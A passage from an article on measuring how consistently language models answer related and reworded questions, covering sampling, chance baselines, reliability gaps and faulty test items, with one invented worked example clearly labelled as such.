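The results for Haiku 3 and GPT-5 Nano are compatible, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval for Haiku 3, based on 105 prompts, runs from about −0.17 to 0.22, and the interval for GPT-5 Nano runs from 0.06 to 0.40. Haiku 3 went out of service before Oesterheld could finish collecting data. All of these experiments test paraphrase consistency, so they don't show whether a model that draws the right implications between philosophical claims is also better at judging them.

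### What an evaluator should report

In this invented example, an evaluator has asked a model about 200 factual claims and their negations. The results below illustrate what a reader must know to interpret a consistency score.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Samples and temperature | 30 per question, at a temperature of 1.0 |
| Conversations | A new one for every sample |
| Accuracy of the most common answers | 90% |
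| Within-question agreement | 97% of samples match the most common answer to their question |
| Between-question conflict | The most common answers to a claim and its negation conflict in 10% of pairs |
| Chance baseline | 18% of pairs |
| Conflict when both questions are in one conversation | 2% of pairs |

The model contradicts itself on one claim in 10, although the 97% figure alone would suggest that it had settled opinions on nearly everything. Independent errors at 90% accuracy would produce contradictions on 18% of claims (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the model's answers to a claim and its negation are connected to some extent. The last row suggests that the model can usually make the two answers consistent when it sees both questions together.

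If an evaluator drew only one answer to each question, and each answer had a 3% chance of differing from the most common one, about 15% of pairs would conflict. The evaluator couldn't tell that about a third of those conflicts came from random variation and that more samples would remove them. If the company that runs the model doesn't let users set the temperature, the evaluator can at least report the exact model version and that the temperature was the default.

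Scores that use several versions of a question also depend on the number of versions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines best-case accuracy as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one version, and reliable accuracy as the share it answers correctly in all of them. The difference is the reliability gap. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each version correctly, its best-case accuracy is nearly 100% with four or 10 versions, but its reliable accuracy is 66% with four and 35% with 10. The gap therefore grows from about 34 to 65 percentage points for the same model.

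Best-case accuracy is also a doubtful measure of what a model knows, because a model that guesses at random would get at least one of four versions of a yes/no question right 94% of the time. Anyone using it to test whether a fact is somewhere in the model should therefore compare it with the result of guessing. People who have to rely on the model's answers should give more weight to reliable accuracy.

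### The cost and quality of related questions

An evaluator can add related questions to a test without making more calls by sampling each question fewer times. For example, 30 calls could go to one question, or to three related questions with 10 samples each. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, the standard error of that rate is 5.5 percentage points with 30 samples and 9.5 points with 10. The smaller samples make each estimate less precise, but the evaluator learns something about two more questions.

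Rarer errors take more answers to measure. To be 95% confident that a model makes fewer than one error in 100,000 answers, a tester needs about 300,000 answers without a mistake. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate such error rates and demonstrates it on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The experiments mostly used relatively small models, and the paper leaves other kinds of question to future work.

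A related question may also be harder than the original, so a wrong answer could reflect missing background knowledge rather than an incoherent belief. For example, calculating the number of poor people from the poverty rate requires knowing the population. A model that put the US population at 150 million could consistently answer that 8 million people were poor and that the poverty rate was above 5%. The tester can check for this by also asking about the population, or prevent it by stating the population in the question.

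Some failures come only from the change in wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median model failed at least one reworded version of 18% of the GSM8K mathematics problems it had solved in the original wording. It also solved at least one reworded version of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. An evaluator can allow for this by testing paraphrases alongside the related questions. If a model fails both equally often, the logical link probably isn't the cause.

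Faulty questions are a more serious problem, because even carefully prepared tests contain them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A test of coherence doesn't need reference answers, but the links between its questions must be right. If each question in a group of five has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, about 23% of groups will contain at least one faulty question.

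Taking more samples won't reveal a faulty link between two questions, because a model that answers both correctly will appear to contradict itself every time. Human checks can help, as when Oesterheld approved each rewrite, and so can comparing models. If several otherwise accurate models all give answers that conflict with the same link, the evaluator should check the question before concluding that the models' beliefs are incoherent.
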